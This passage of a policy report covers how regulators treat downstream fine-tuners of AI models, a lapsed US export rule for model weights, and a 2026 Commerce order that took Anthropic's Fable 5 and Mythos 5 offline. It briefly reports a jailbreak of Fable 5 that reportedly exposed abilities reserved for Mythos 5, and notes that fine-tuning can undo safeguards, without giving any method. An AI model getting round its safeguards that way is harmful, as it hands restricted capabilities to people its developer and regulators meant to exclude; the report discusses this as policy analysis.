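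Hacker and Holweg also point out that a developer can avoid the general-purpose rules by making a model narrow enough. They would limit this exemption to models with a few specific tasks, such as correcting syntax in one programming language. A looser reading could exempt the chemistry assistant because of what it normally does, even though its weights might still contain most of the general model.

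### Regulating only some of the people who fine-tune

Many parties modify models, from individuals to large corporations. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, expect that regulators will need to make the original developers reduce the risks of later modifications. They would impose direct duties only on modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. These modifiers might have to test for new dangerous capabilities or report incidents.

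There is a case for regulating some modifiers directly, because they can undo the original developer's safeguards and that developer can't foresee every change. But regulating all of them would fall heavily on small firms, many of which know too little about the underlying model to test it properly. Voluntary guidance would avoid that burden, but Williams and colleagues think it may not be enough by itself.

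A targeted rule for the chemistry assistant could cover a firm that trains it on pathogen data and exempt the many firms that add only their own laboratory records. That exemption would be much safer if the company had removed the assistant's virology knowledge rather than only suppressed it.

It is too early to judge how the EU will enforce its rules against modifiers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and others, sent to more than 30 companies,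 covered copyright and missing summaries of training data. Mondaq describes no request aimed specifically at modifiers.

### US export rules for weights

In the United States, the main legal restriction on who may receive a model has come from export law. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The second exemption fits the earlier cost model, because restricting a model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. Under that exemption, a developer could also release other developers' closed models from the licence requirement by publishing the weights of a more powerful model.

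The rule never took effect in practice. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised to formally repeal and replace it. It isn't clear that it had done either by June 2026. The exemption matters little without the rule, but US export regulations generally don't cover published software and technology.

### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

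On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its hosted models Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably screen its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

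Anthropic had described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted in Mythos 5, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The public could use Fable 5, but only selected customers could use Mythos 5, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 could give anyone some of the abilities that Anthropic reserved for those customers. The order followed an Amazon researcher's report of such a jailbreak, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

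The seriousness of the jailbreak is disputed. Anthropic called it narrow and said other models already on the market could do the same things. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that the order was also motivated by fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

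On 26 June the department allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic said they were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had more safeguards. Officials may have trusted the choice of customers more than the safeguards, but they don't seem to have explained the decision. On the same day OpenAI, at the government's request, limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The department lifted its restrictions on both Anthropic models on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

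The legal basis is uncertain. The weights of such models stay in the United States, as Reddie points out, so it is hard to say what Anthropic exported. The Commerce Department treated access to a model as an export, an approach that Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls novel. Hoefer warns that decisions made by letter can build up into a general policy without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation.

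Shevlane had suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, so that developers would not decide alone. In this case a government decided, but it published no criteria for applicants to meet. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI said that this kind of approval shouldn't become the long-term default.

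The order could work within hours only because Anthropic hosted both models. Export rules generally don't cover published material, so a developer might avoid such an order by publishing its weights first.
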